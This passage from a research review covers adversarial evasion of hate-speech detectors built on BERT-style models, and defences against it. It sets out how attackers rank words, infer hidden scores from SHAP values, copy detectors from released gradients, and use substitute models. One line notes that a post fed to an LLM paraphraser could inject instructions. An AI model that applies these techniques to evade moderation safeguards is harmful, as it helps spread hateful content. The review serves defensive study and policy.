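They also trained and tested on the same attack, so the results don't show how well the method would recognise a different one. The method performed much worse even when just the dataset changed. A classifier trained on Yelp scored 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDb, where guessing would score about 0.5. None of the datasets contained hate speech.

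### Masking words and measuring the change

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) use the target model's embeddings to look for altered texts. They propose that an altered text has an unstable embedding, so masking an important word shifts it more than it would for an ordinary text.

GPS first ranks the words by the size of the gradient, then masks the top 20 one at a time. For each masked word k, it computes

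$$s_k=1-\frac{e(T)\cdot e(T_k)}{\|e(T)\|\,\|e(T_k)\|}$$

Here e(T) is the embedding of the full text and e(T_k) is the embedding with word k masked. The result is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and increases with the angle between them. A small LSTM then takes each word's importance and movement as input, in text order, and classifies the text as altered or unaltered.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDB, AG News and Yelp, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa as targets. Masking an important word moved the embedding by 0.028 on average in altered texts and by 0.014 in ordinary ones. The ratio was almost the same for words chosen at random, but the ranking still mattered for detection. Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and target, the accuracies were:

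| Method | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, gradient ranking | 83% | 89% | 93% |
| GPS, random words | 71% | 78% | 83% |
| TextShield | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Sharpness | 85% | 87% | 85% |

TextShield combines several gradient-based word scores, and the sharpness method measures how quickly the target model's error grows with small changes to a text. GPS does best on typos and TextFooler's synonyms, but slightly worse than the sharpness method on BERT-Attack, whose replacements fit the context better. Tuck and Verma report over 85% accuracy. The average is above that figure, but 5 of the 18 individual results are not, and the lowest is 75.5%.

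GPS worked fairly well on attacks it hadn't seen in training. After training on TextFooler, its F1 score was 0.92 on DeepWordBug and 0.84 on BERT-Attack. But after training on DeepWordBug's typos, it scored only 0.65 on BERT-Attack, so a platform should train it on the subtler attacks. When the dataset or the target model changed between training and testing, it scored between 0.83 and 0.88.

The running time of GPS depends mainly on how many words it masks. Masking five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking fifty. In the timing tests, GPS took 28 to 249 seconds depending on the dataset and the number of words, compared with 51 to 86 for the sharpness method and 111 to 233 for TextShield. GPS also needs access to the model's internals, which a platform running its own detector has but a customer of a commercial moderation service doesn't.

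False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Half the texts in these tests were altered, but on a real platform the share would be much lower. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are altered and the check is right 89% of the time on both altered and unaltered posts. It catches 89 altered posts and wrongly flags 1,089 others, so about 8% of the posts it flags are altered. That might be acceptable for choosing which posts get a slower second check, but not for removing posts automatically.

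GPS hasn't been tested on hate speech or against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could try several synonyms and keep one that changes the label but leaves the embedding stable. This would probably take more queries and a substitute model, but the study doesn't show how much harder the attack would be.

### Averaging over paraphrases

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that doesn't use attributions, but tests it against an attack that uses them. Yidong Chai also led the work on XATA, the attack that ranks words with LIME or SHAP.

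When a post arrives, a Llama language model writes several paraphrases of it. The detector scores the post and all the paraphrases, and the system averages the scores. Suppose someone posts "you are a useless jester", which scores 0.38 on the clown detector. Two paraphrases might say "useless clown" and score 0.82 each, and a third might say "hopeless fool" and score 0.12. The average is 0.54, so the system flags the post. If one of the first two had kept "jester", the average would be 0.43 and the post would stay up.

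Chai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance of a correct decision with N paraphrases:

$$P(\text{correct})\ge 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

σ² is the variance of the score from one wording to another, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, four paraphrases guarantee at least 80% and nine guarantee at least 90%. But the proof needs the scores to vary independently and the expected score to be on the right side of the threshold. Paraphrases that all keep the attacker's word break the first condition. A detector that misses an implicit insult in any wording breaks the second.

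The full system adds three components:

- Five detectors (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) score every version of the post.
- A small neural network weights the scores. It starts by trusting detectors whose scores stay steady across the paraphrases, and paraphrases on which the detectors agree.
- Adversarial training alternates between the detectors and the weighting network, using separate data for each.

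The starting weights have an obvious weakness, because a detector that misses every version of a post is also perfectly steady.

### Results under attack

The main experiments used PHEME, a set of 6,425 tweets labelled as rumours or not. The first one tested paraphrasing without the weighting network or the special training. The last column of the table is the explanation-driven attack by Kumbam and colleagues, which, as Chai and colleagues describe it, uses a method such as LIME to choose the words. These are the attack success rates:

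| Defence | Typos | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Explanation-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| BERT, adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| BERT, text cleaned by a language model | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| BERT, paraphrases | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Five detectors, paraphrases | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

The explanation-driven attack was the most successful against 15 of the 16 detectors in the full comparison. This doesn't show that explanations caused its success, because the attack can make several kinds of edits, while the typo and synonym attacks each make only one.

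Paraphrasing provides most of the protection. It cut the explanation-driven attack's success rate on BERT by 43 percentage points, and using five detectors cut it by another 12. Cleaning the text with a language model did nearly as well as paraphrasing, and slightly better against rephrasing attacks.

In a second experiment, Chai and colleagues trained the full system on the other three attacks and tested it on the explanation-driven one. They then removed or replaced one component at a time:

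| Version | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13.2% | 82.9% |
| Usual adversarial training, detectors only | 13.9% | 82.5% |
| No starting weights based on steadiness | 14.2% | 82.0% |
| Fixed weights | 14.8% | 81.7% |
| No adversarial training | 16.8% | 79.3% |
| One detector (XLNet) | 23.1% | 68.8% |
| One detector (BERT) | 30.7% | 65.1% |

Having several detectors matters far more than how the system weights them. A platform could get most of the benefit by using paraphrases, five detectors and ordinary adversarial training. This would still take a lot of computation, since with nine paraphrases every post needs 50 detector scores as well as the language model's output.

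The evidence on hate speech is more limited. Chai and colleagues also tested ETHOS, a set of 998 comments labelled for hate speech, and 10,319 posts from a white supremacist forum. They report that the system improved detection under attack on all three datasets, but the main text gives figures only for the rumours. The ETHOS test set has 100 comments, about 44 of them hateful. With so few hateful comments, an attack success rate near 20% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is too wide to tell the better defences apart.

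The paper rightly assumes that attackers know the details of the detector, but it uses ready-made attacks. In the second experiment, every defence faced the same altered tweets, so the attack can't have adapted to each defence. An attacker who knew about the paraphrasing could also generate paraphrases and keep only changes that lower the average score. The system also pastes the post into the language model's prompt, so a post might contain instructions that change the paraphrases. The main experiments don't test either possibility.

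### How long a repair lasts

Platforms keep retraining their detectors as language changes, and each update could undo an earlier repair. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, set out to measure this on three hate-speech models: a BERT, a RoBERTa and a model called CNERG. They retrained all three on altered tweets from a dataset about irony, then attacked them on tweets from two other datasets, one labelled for hate and one for offensive language. The accuracies under attack were:

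| Model | Irony: before | Irony: after | Hate: before | Hate: after | Offensive: before | Offensive: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 14.9% | 70.1% | 12.0% | 18.9% | 6.8% | 12.9% |
| BERT | 12.7% | 78.4% | 13.4% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 16.7% |
| CNERG | 11.0% | 63.0% | 11.9% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 11.8% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 52 to 66 points on the irony tweets but by only 6 to 9 points on the other two datasets. Omar and Mohaisen conclude that its benefits shrink as a model is applied to new data.

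The experiment doesn't show forgetting, because they never went back to the irony tweets. To measure it, they would have had to train the repaired models on new ordinary tweets and then repeat the irony attack. The models may have forgotten nothing and instead learned a repair that didn't carry over from irony to hate speech. The result is still a useful warning that a repair made with one kind of post may give little protection on another.

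Even the gains on irony may be overstated. Omar and Mohaisen say they split their adversarial examples into training and test sets. If the irony figures come from the test set, they measure resistance to texts made before the repair. An attacker who searched for new weaknesses in the repaired model would probably succeed more often.

A proper test would attack a repaired detector, update it with a few months of ordinary posts, and run a fresh attack on the same kind of text after each update. It should also include a detector that sees some adversarial examples in every update. Omar and Mohaisen suggest other remedies, such as changing the order of training or reserving part of the model for adversarial examples, but leave them for later work. Methods designed for hate-speech detection, such as the *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection* (Zhang, Tian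 and colleagues, 2026), would also be worth testing this way. Until someone runs this test, an operator can't assume that a repair survives an update and should repeat the attacks after every one.

### Training on the words people marked

A developer can also try to prevent bad reliance from the start by showing the model which words people consider hateful. *X-MuTeST* does this for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English texts. In the first stage of training, the model minimises

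$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Bigl(-\sum_i R_i\log a_i\Bigr)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

R is 1 for a word that people marked and 0 for any other, a is the word's share of the model's attention, and the last term penalises wrong labels. Suppose people marked "useless" and "clown" in the clown post. If the model spreads its attention equally over the five words, the sum in brackets is 3.2. If it gives each insult 45%, the sum falls to 1.6. Setting α to 0.3 moderately encourages attention to the marked words.

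The second stage replaces the human marks with words that are important to the model's output. The published formula for this looks wrong, because it gives a word a high score when the model's output for that word alone differs a lot from its output for the whole text. On the clown detector, the single-word part of the formula would give "you" 0.70 and "clown" only 0.32. The method's explanations match the human marks fairly well, so the program may calculate something different from the formula.

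Training on human marks improved accuracy, for example from 79.3% to 84.6% for one model on the Telugu texts. But the study doesn't attack any of its models, so it provides no evidence on whether the training makes them harder to evade, either for attackers who know about it or for those who don't.

Training on human marks could make a detector easier or harder to attack. In the same Telugu model, removing the five words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.65 before this training and by 0.74 after it. The decision had come to depend more on a few words, which should help an attacker who can disguise them with a misspelling. But if those words make the post hateful, replacing them with milder ones would often leave a post that no longer needs flagging.

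## Who should see an explanation: users, auditors and attackers

A platform that computes word scores to repair its detector has to decide who else may see them. The author of a removed post could use them to appeal, and an auditor could use them to look for bias. An attacker could use them to choose which words to change, but can often compute similar scores without the platform's help. Keeping the scores secret therefore protects the detector more when attackers would find it hard to compute their own.

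### Released explanations and attacker-computed ones

In their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, work out whether a record was in its training data, or reconstruct someone's private data. They exclude ordinary adversarial examples, so their results don't measure how easily someone could evade a detector. They also found little mature work on text.

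An attacker trying to evade a detector can get an explanation from the service in reply to a query, or derive one from the service's predictions or a substitute model. A platform that stops releasing explanations blocks only the first route. TextFooler and LimeAttack use the second, since they rank words using the target model's outputs.

The review also covers explanations that reach an attacker through other people. Users might share the explanations they received for their removed posts, and an attacker could pool them. Gniewkowski and colleagues needed SHAP values from only 40 articles to build a word ranking that helped them fool BERT on 11% of other articles. An attacker with a published list of a detector's most influential words wouldn't have to build a ranking.

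Oksuz and colleagues also distinguish what an attacker knows about a model from what the service returns. Suppose the clown detector's operator keeps the weights secret but returns the score, 0.82, and the slope for each word, 0.22 for "useless" and 0.30 for "clown". Each slope is score × (1 − score) × weight, so an attacker can divide the slopes by 0.82 × 0.18 to get weights of about 1.5 and 2.0. The attacker can then work out the starting value of −2 from the score, and so copy the whole detector from one reply. Real networks are much harder to copy, but in one study in the review, 10 queries that returned slopes were as useful for copying a digit classifier as 1,000 that returned labels.

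To measure what an explanation adds, the review compares the same attacker with and without it:

$$\Delta=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q)$$

For evasion, M would be the success rate of attack A, o the detector's ordinary output, e the explanation, K the attacker's other knowledge and Q the number of queries. Neither Kumbam and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues make this comparison for hate speech, but the number of queries saved is easy to calculate.

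### What a released explanation saves

Suppose an attacker wants to rank the words of a 20-word post:

| What the attacker uses | Queries |
|---|---|
| Word scores released by the platform | 1 |
| Detector's score, deleting one word at a time | 21 |
| Detector's score, LIME with 500 altered copies | 500 |
| Detector's score, exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 |

An attacker who can see the score has little reason to run LIME, because deleting one word at a time and checking the score ranks the words of a short post about as well. A released explanation therefore saves the attacker 20 queries, rather than the 499 it would save if they needed LIME. Perspective's free service allows one request per second, so 20 queries take 20 seconds.

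An attacker who is given a ranking of the words by importance still has to find replacements. TextFooler used about 51 queries per film review, on reviews averaging 18 words, so being given the ranking would have saved roughly a third of the queries. On Shen and colleagues' longer texts, it would have saved 20% to 32%.

The explanation helps an attacker more if they see only the model's decisions. Fully ranking 20 words from yes-or-no answers would take at least 62 queries, and even a rough ranking is hard to get if the attacker has to publish a post for every query. If the explanation spares the attacker twenty removed posts, that could keep their account from being suspended.

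An attacker can also use SHAP values to work out changes in the score, because the values add up to the difference between the post's score and a baseline. For "you are a useless clown", they add up to 0.70. If the attacker changes "useless" to "hopeless", the post is still flagged, but the values add up to 0.38. The attacker now knows that the change lowered the score by 0.32, even though the platform never displayed a score. Releasing SHAP values with every decision would therefore undo much of the benefit of hiding the score.

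Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar failure in privacy protection. A defence called MemGuard disguised a model's confidence scores but not its explanations, and attacks that used the explanations still worked well.

Explanations also use the platform's computing power. The attacker sends one query, but if the platform uses LIME with 500 copies, it has to run the detector 500 times. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the number of queries and the number of detector runs.

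### Withholding explanations, hiding scores and limiting queries

Withholding word scores forces an attacker who can see the detector's output scores to make about 20 more queries for a short post, but it hardly hinders one who has a good substitute model. Shen and colleagues trained substitutes that agreed with the real detectors on 93% to 96% of texts. They then ran TextFooler on the substitutes and sent each altered text to the real detector once. Between 21% and 50% of the texts evaded it, depending on the detector and the substitute. Becker and colleagues found a similar range, 21% to 53%, on a fresh sample.

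Attacks designed on a substitute model trained on the target's outputs for just 100 texts evaded TweetHate 23% of the time, rising to 47% with outputs for 4,000 texts. A direct TextFooler attack uses 207 to 329 queries per text, so the substitute trained on 4,000 texts would need fewer queries overall after 13 to 20 attacked texts, though its attacks would succeed only about half as often as direct ones.

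Honest users lose more from this secrecy. Someone whose remark about the clown at the party was removed has to guess why, unless they are told that the detector reacted to "clown".

Hiding the score is a stronger defence, because an attacker who sees only decisions usually needs several times as many queries. Ordinary users would lose nothing, because platforms don't usually show them a score. But businesses that buy a moderation service need scores to set their own thresholds, and auditors need them to measure how much a group's name changes the detector's confidence.

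Rounding the scores to one decimal place would be a compromise, but it would hide only small effects. In the clown detector with two weights of 5.0, deleting one insult lowers the score from 0.9997 to 0.95, and both round to 1.0. In the original detector, the drop from 0.82 to 0.50 would still be obvious.

Limiting queries slows every attack route except the use of a substitute model that the attacker already has. Shen and colleagues suggest watching for large numbers of similar queries, since most of their direct attacks needed more than a hundred per text. They recommend trying to detect attackers who use substitutes while they collect the target model's answers. Attackers can spread their queries over several accounts, and Oksuz and colleagues warn that explanations make each query more informative, so counting queries becomes less reliable.

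Auditors send the same kind of traffic as attackers. To test for bias, they take one sentence and change only the group's name, or make hundreds of altered copies. At one request per second, Balkır and colleagues' 66,120 copies would take over 18 hours, while a TextFooler attack on 120 texts would take about 11 hours. A strict rate limit for everyone could therefore hinder an audit more than an attack. Platforms can avoid this by giving registered auditors a higher limit.

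### The gaming argument

The usual argument for secrecy is that people who know how a rule works will find ways round it. In *SoK*, a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conclude that explanations make evasion easier. The evidence they cite concerns gradient-based explanations, which reveal how to move an input across the model's decision boundary. Attackers can also design an input that makes the model produce both the wrong label and an explanation they have chosen. A moderator who trusted the explanation might then approve a hateful post.

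The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game decisions in fewer situations than operators tend to claim. Disclosure helps people game a system only if it reveals something they can change, and if the change fools the system without altering what it is meant to measure. A student who studies algebra after learning that an exam covers it isn't gaming the exam. Cofone and Strandburg also point out that disclosure can be partial.

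For hate speech, the argument depends on what the platform discloses. If it announces a rule against insulting people, the person who wrote the clown post can comply by dropping the insult. But that person can keep the insult by writing "jester" if the platform discloses that the detector reacts to "clown". Words are easy to change, so this is one of the cases where gaming is a real danger.

An explanation may not help an attacker if it points to a word that the attacker needs to keep, such as the name of the targeted group. It also helps honest users, who may realise that the word that caused the removal was offensive and rewrite the post politely, which is what the platform wants.

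The gaming argument is therefore strongest where the detector uses a poor proxy and the attacker can't easily find it another way. If the attacker already has the model or can query its scores, secrecy mostly keeps the information from honest users. The operator should also be trying to fix a poor proxy.

### Appeals, audits and bias

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for disclosure in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says that people can't challenge a wrong or discriminatory decision if they don't know why software made it, and that companies then escape scrutiny. Its examples include credit, insurance, jobs and housing, but the argument applies equally to a removed post.

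An appeal doesn't always need word scores, though. The author's best argument about the party remark is that it insults nobody, and to make that argument the author only needs to know that the platform removed the remark for insulting a person. The score for "clown" would add a likely cause of the mistake, which could help the platform correct similar ones.

An explanation's scores can also mislead. In one of Balkır and colleagues' detectors, LIME's scores did not reveal a strong bias against posts that mention Muslims. Kumbam and colleagues warn in *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience* that a simplified explanation may not reflect what the model does.

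An accurate score could also do harm. If people learn from it that naming their own religion gets posts removed, some will stop naming it, while the platform remains biased against them.

Finding bias requires data on many decisions, which a single user doesn't have. An auditor who swaps group names, as Wang and colleagues did, benefits more from permission to send many queries and see the model's scores than from a word score attached to each removal.

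Researchers also have little evidence about how well explanations help the people who receive them. *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), found that researchers had tested explanations on users in only 14% of cases. Those users were mostly security specialists, who have more training in reading such output than the average person appealing a removal.

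### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers illegal content, in which it includes illegal hate speech, and also regulates how platforms enforce their own rules. Article 17, which the compliance firm Prighter reprints in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give affected users "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty applies when a service removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The statement must include:

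- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers
- the facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post
- any use of automated tools to find the post or make the decision
- the law or the term that the service relied on, and why the post violates it
- how the user can challenge the decision

For the clown post, a platform might write: "We removed your post because it insults another person, which our rules on harassment forbid. Software detected the post and removed it without human review. You can appeal for free within six months." This probably meets the requirements, although a real notice would also have to mention the other ways to challenge the decision.

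Nothing on the list requires word-level attributions. The service must disclose that it used software, but it has to explain why the post broke the rule rather than how the detector made its calculation. The article also requires the statement to be as precise as reasonably possible and to let the user challenge the decision effectively. For a long post, that may mean pointing to the offending passage, but it's hard to see why it would mean giving each word a number.

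The service needn't send a statement in three main cases: it has no electronic contact details for the user, the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material, or it is carrying out an official order to act against illegal content. The exception for commercial material covers spammers, who often use fake accounts to manipulate a service. No similar exception covers people who post hate speech, so the service must give them a reason even if it suspects they will use it to evade the detector, though it can limit the detail.

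Article 24 of the Act provides a good reason not to put word scores in these statements. It requires online platforms, other than small ones, to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. If the statements contained word scores, attackers could download explanations for a huge number of removals and wouldn't need to query the detector.

### The AI Act and data-protection law

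The EU's AI Act contains a right to an explanation, but it almost certainly doesn't apply to ordinary content moderation. According to *Article 86*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the right covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes certain systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not software that moderates social media posts.

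Even for a listed system, the duty to explain applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The wording doesn't mention feature attributions.

The date the right takes effect is less clear, but it matters little for moderation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a later amendment postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed rules are in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The right may therefore already apply formally, although the rules for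 classifying systems as high-risk don't apply yet.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to refer to the General Data Protection Regulation, among other laws. That regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. The Digital Services Act leaves data-protection law in force, so a user could rely on both.

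In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this information must explain, in a way the person can understand, which personal data the company used and how. A complicated formula isn't enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims the explanation contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

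For a removed post, this could mean telling the author that the post would have stayed up without the word "clown". That is close to deletion importance, so data-protection law offers a better argument for word-level explanations than the Digital Services Act or the AI Act. But it applies only if no person had a real part in the decision and the effects were significant. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied it to X's automated restriction of a user's account. Removing one mildly insulting post would probably not qualify.

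### Coarser explanations and access by role

A platform can give users less detail by naming only the most important word, but this gives little protection against attackers. If the clown post's author replaces "clown" and the platform then removes the new version because of "useless", the two removals have revealed both insults. The attacker learns the ranking one word at a time, without the queries needed to test each word by deleting it.

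Pointing to a sentence reveals less than pointing to individual words. For a post with five sentences of 13 words each, an attacker who can see scores would need 19 queries to find the most important sentence and rank its words: one for the full post, five to delete each sentence in turn and 13 to delete each word in the chosen sentence. If the platform highlights the sentence, the attacker can skip only the five sentence deletions, while the post's author still learns which part to defend or rewrite.

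Adding noise to word scores is a less promising defence. "Clown" has a SHAP value of 0.41 and "useless" 0.29, so changing each by less than 0.06 can't reverse their order. An attacker who can request the explanation repeatedly can also average away random noise. In one image study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, altering the explanations changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

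The other approach is to give different people different explanations. Nadeem and colleagues criticise security research for giving explanations to users and developers in ways that also reveal those explanations to adversaries. In their field, the user is typically an analyst who examines suspicious software, and the adversary is the person who wrote it, so a company can show the explanation to the analyst and hide it from the adversary. In content moderation, the person entitled to a reason is the one whose post was removed, who may also be the attacker. The platform can't separate the two by role, so any explanation it gives to people whose posts it removes has to be safe for attackers to see.

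It can be more open with other people. A sensible arrangement would be:

| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| Author of a removed post | The rule, the passage, whether software decided, and how to appeal |
| Moderator handling the appeal | The same, plus word scores and the detector's score |
| Auditor or approved researcher | Scores for large numbers of test sentences, including altered copies |
| Public | Error rates, including false alarms for each group |

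The moderator could use the word scores to recognise a false alarm such as the party remark, while an attacker who kept reposting would never see the scores. This arrangement fits the Digital Services Act, which requires all but small online platforms to handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by software alone. The moderator would need to know that word scores can be wrong, because otherwise the scores might make a mistaken flag look convincing.

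The Act already gives auditors and researchers special access to the largest platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Independent auditors examine these platforms every year, regulators can ask the platforms to explain how their algorithms work, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. Detailed rules for researchers' access took effect in October 2025. If a data request would create serious security problems, the platform can ask to change it but must propose another way to provide suitable data.

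Access by role works only if explanations stay with the people meant to see them. Oksuz and colleagues recommend restricting who can open stored explanations, recording each use and deleting the explanations after a set time. These controls don't stop an attacker from working out word scores independently, so the platform still needs to limit ordinary accounts' queries and make the detector harder to fool.

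### Publishing an attack

Researchers who attack detectors face the same choice as platforms. A paper that explains an attack lets developers test their models and lets other researchers check the results, but it may also help someone spread hate speech.

In *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience*, Kumbam and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their attacks to weaken detectors and spread harmful content. They respond by drawing attention to the trade-off between explainability and robustness and urging developers to balance the two. This does little to prevent misuse, and the evidence for the trade-off is weak. But they had little to withhold and no company to warn, because they attacked models they had trained themselves, using public data and a public attack library.

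Shen and colleagues attacked live services, so they had more reason to be careful. They sent the draft paper and the labelled dataset to OpenAI, to Google's Jigsaw and to the developers of the open-source detectors, with a letter highlighting the attacks' high success rates. OpenAI and Jigsaw acknowledged the message, but the open-source developers hadn't replied by the time of the paper. The team keeps its code and data in a restricted archive and reviews each applicant by hand.

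Notifying a developer before publication helps less here than it does with an ordinary software flaw, which an update can often fix. A detector's dependence on particular words is harder to fix. TextFooler still evaded OpenAI's newer model more than 90% of the time, so researchers who waited for a fix might never have published.

Although the data was restricted, Becker and colleagues were able to work from the original team's files and found the mismatched thresholds, which the paper alone wouldn't have revealed. But the files didn't include the code for generating the dataset, labelling it or choosing thresholds, so they had to write that themselves. The restriction offers limited protection against a capable attacker, because TextFooler and the other word-ranking attacks were already public. Its main benefit is keeping a ready-made collection of hateful texts, and of versions that evade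 detectors, away from people who couldn't easily produce their own.

Becker and colleagues also restricted access to their own data, but they didn't notify the detectors' owners. Their reason was that the findings closely matched the original ones, which the owners already had. That is reasonable for Perspective and TweetHate, but less convincing for omni-moderation, which the original study hadn't tested and which OpenAI still offers. They could have told OpenAI, with little effort, that its current model was still easy to evade.
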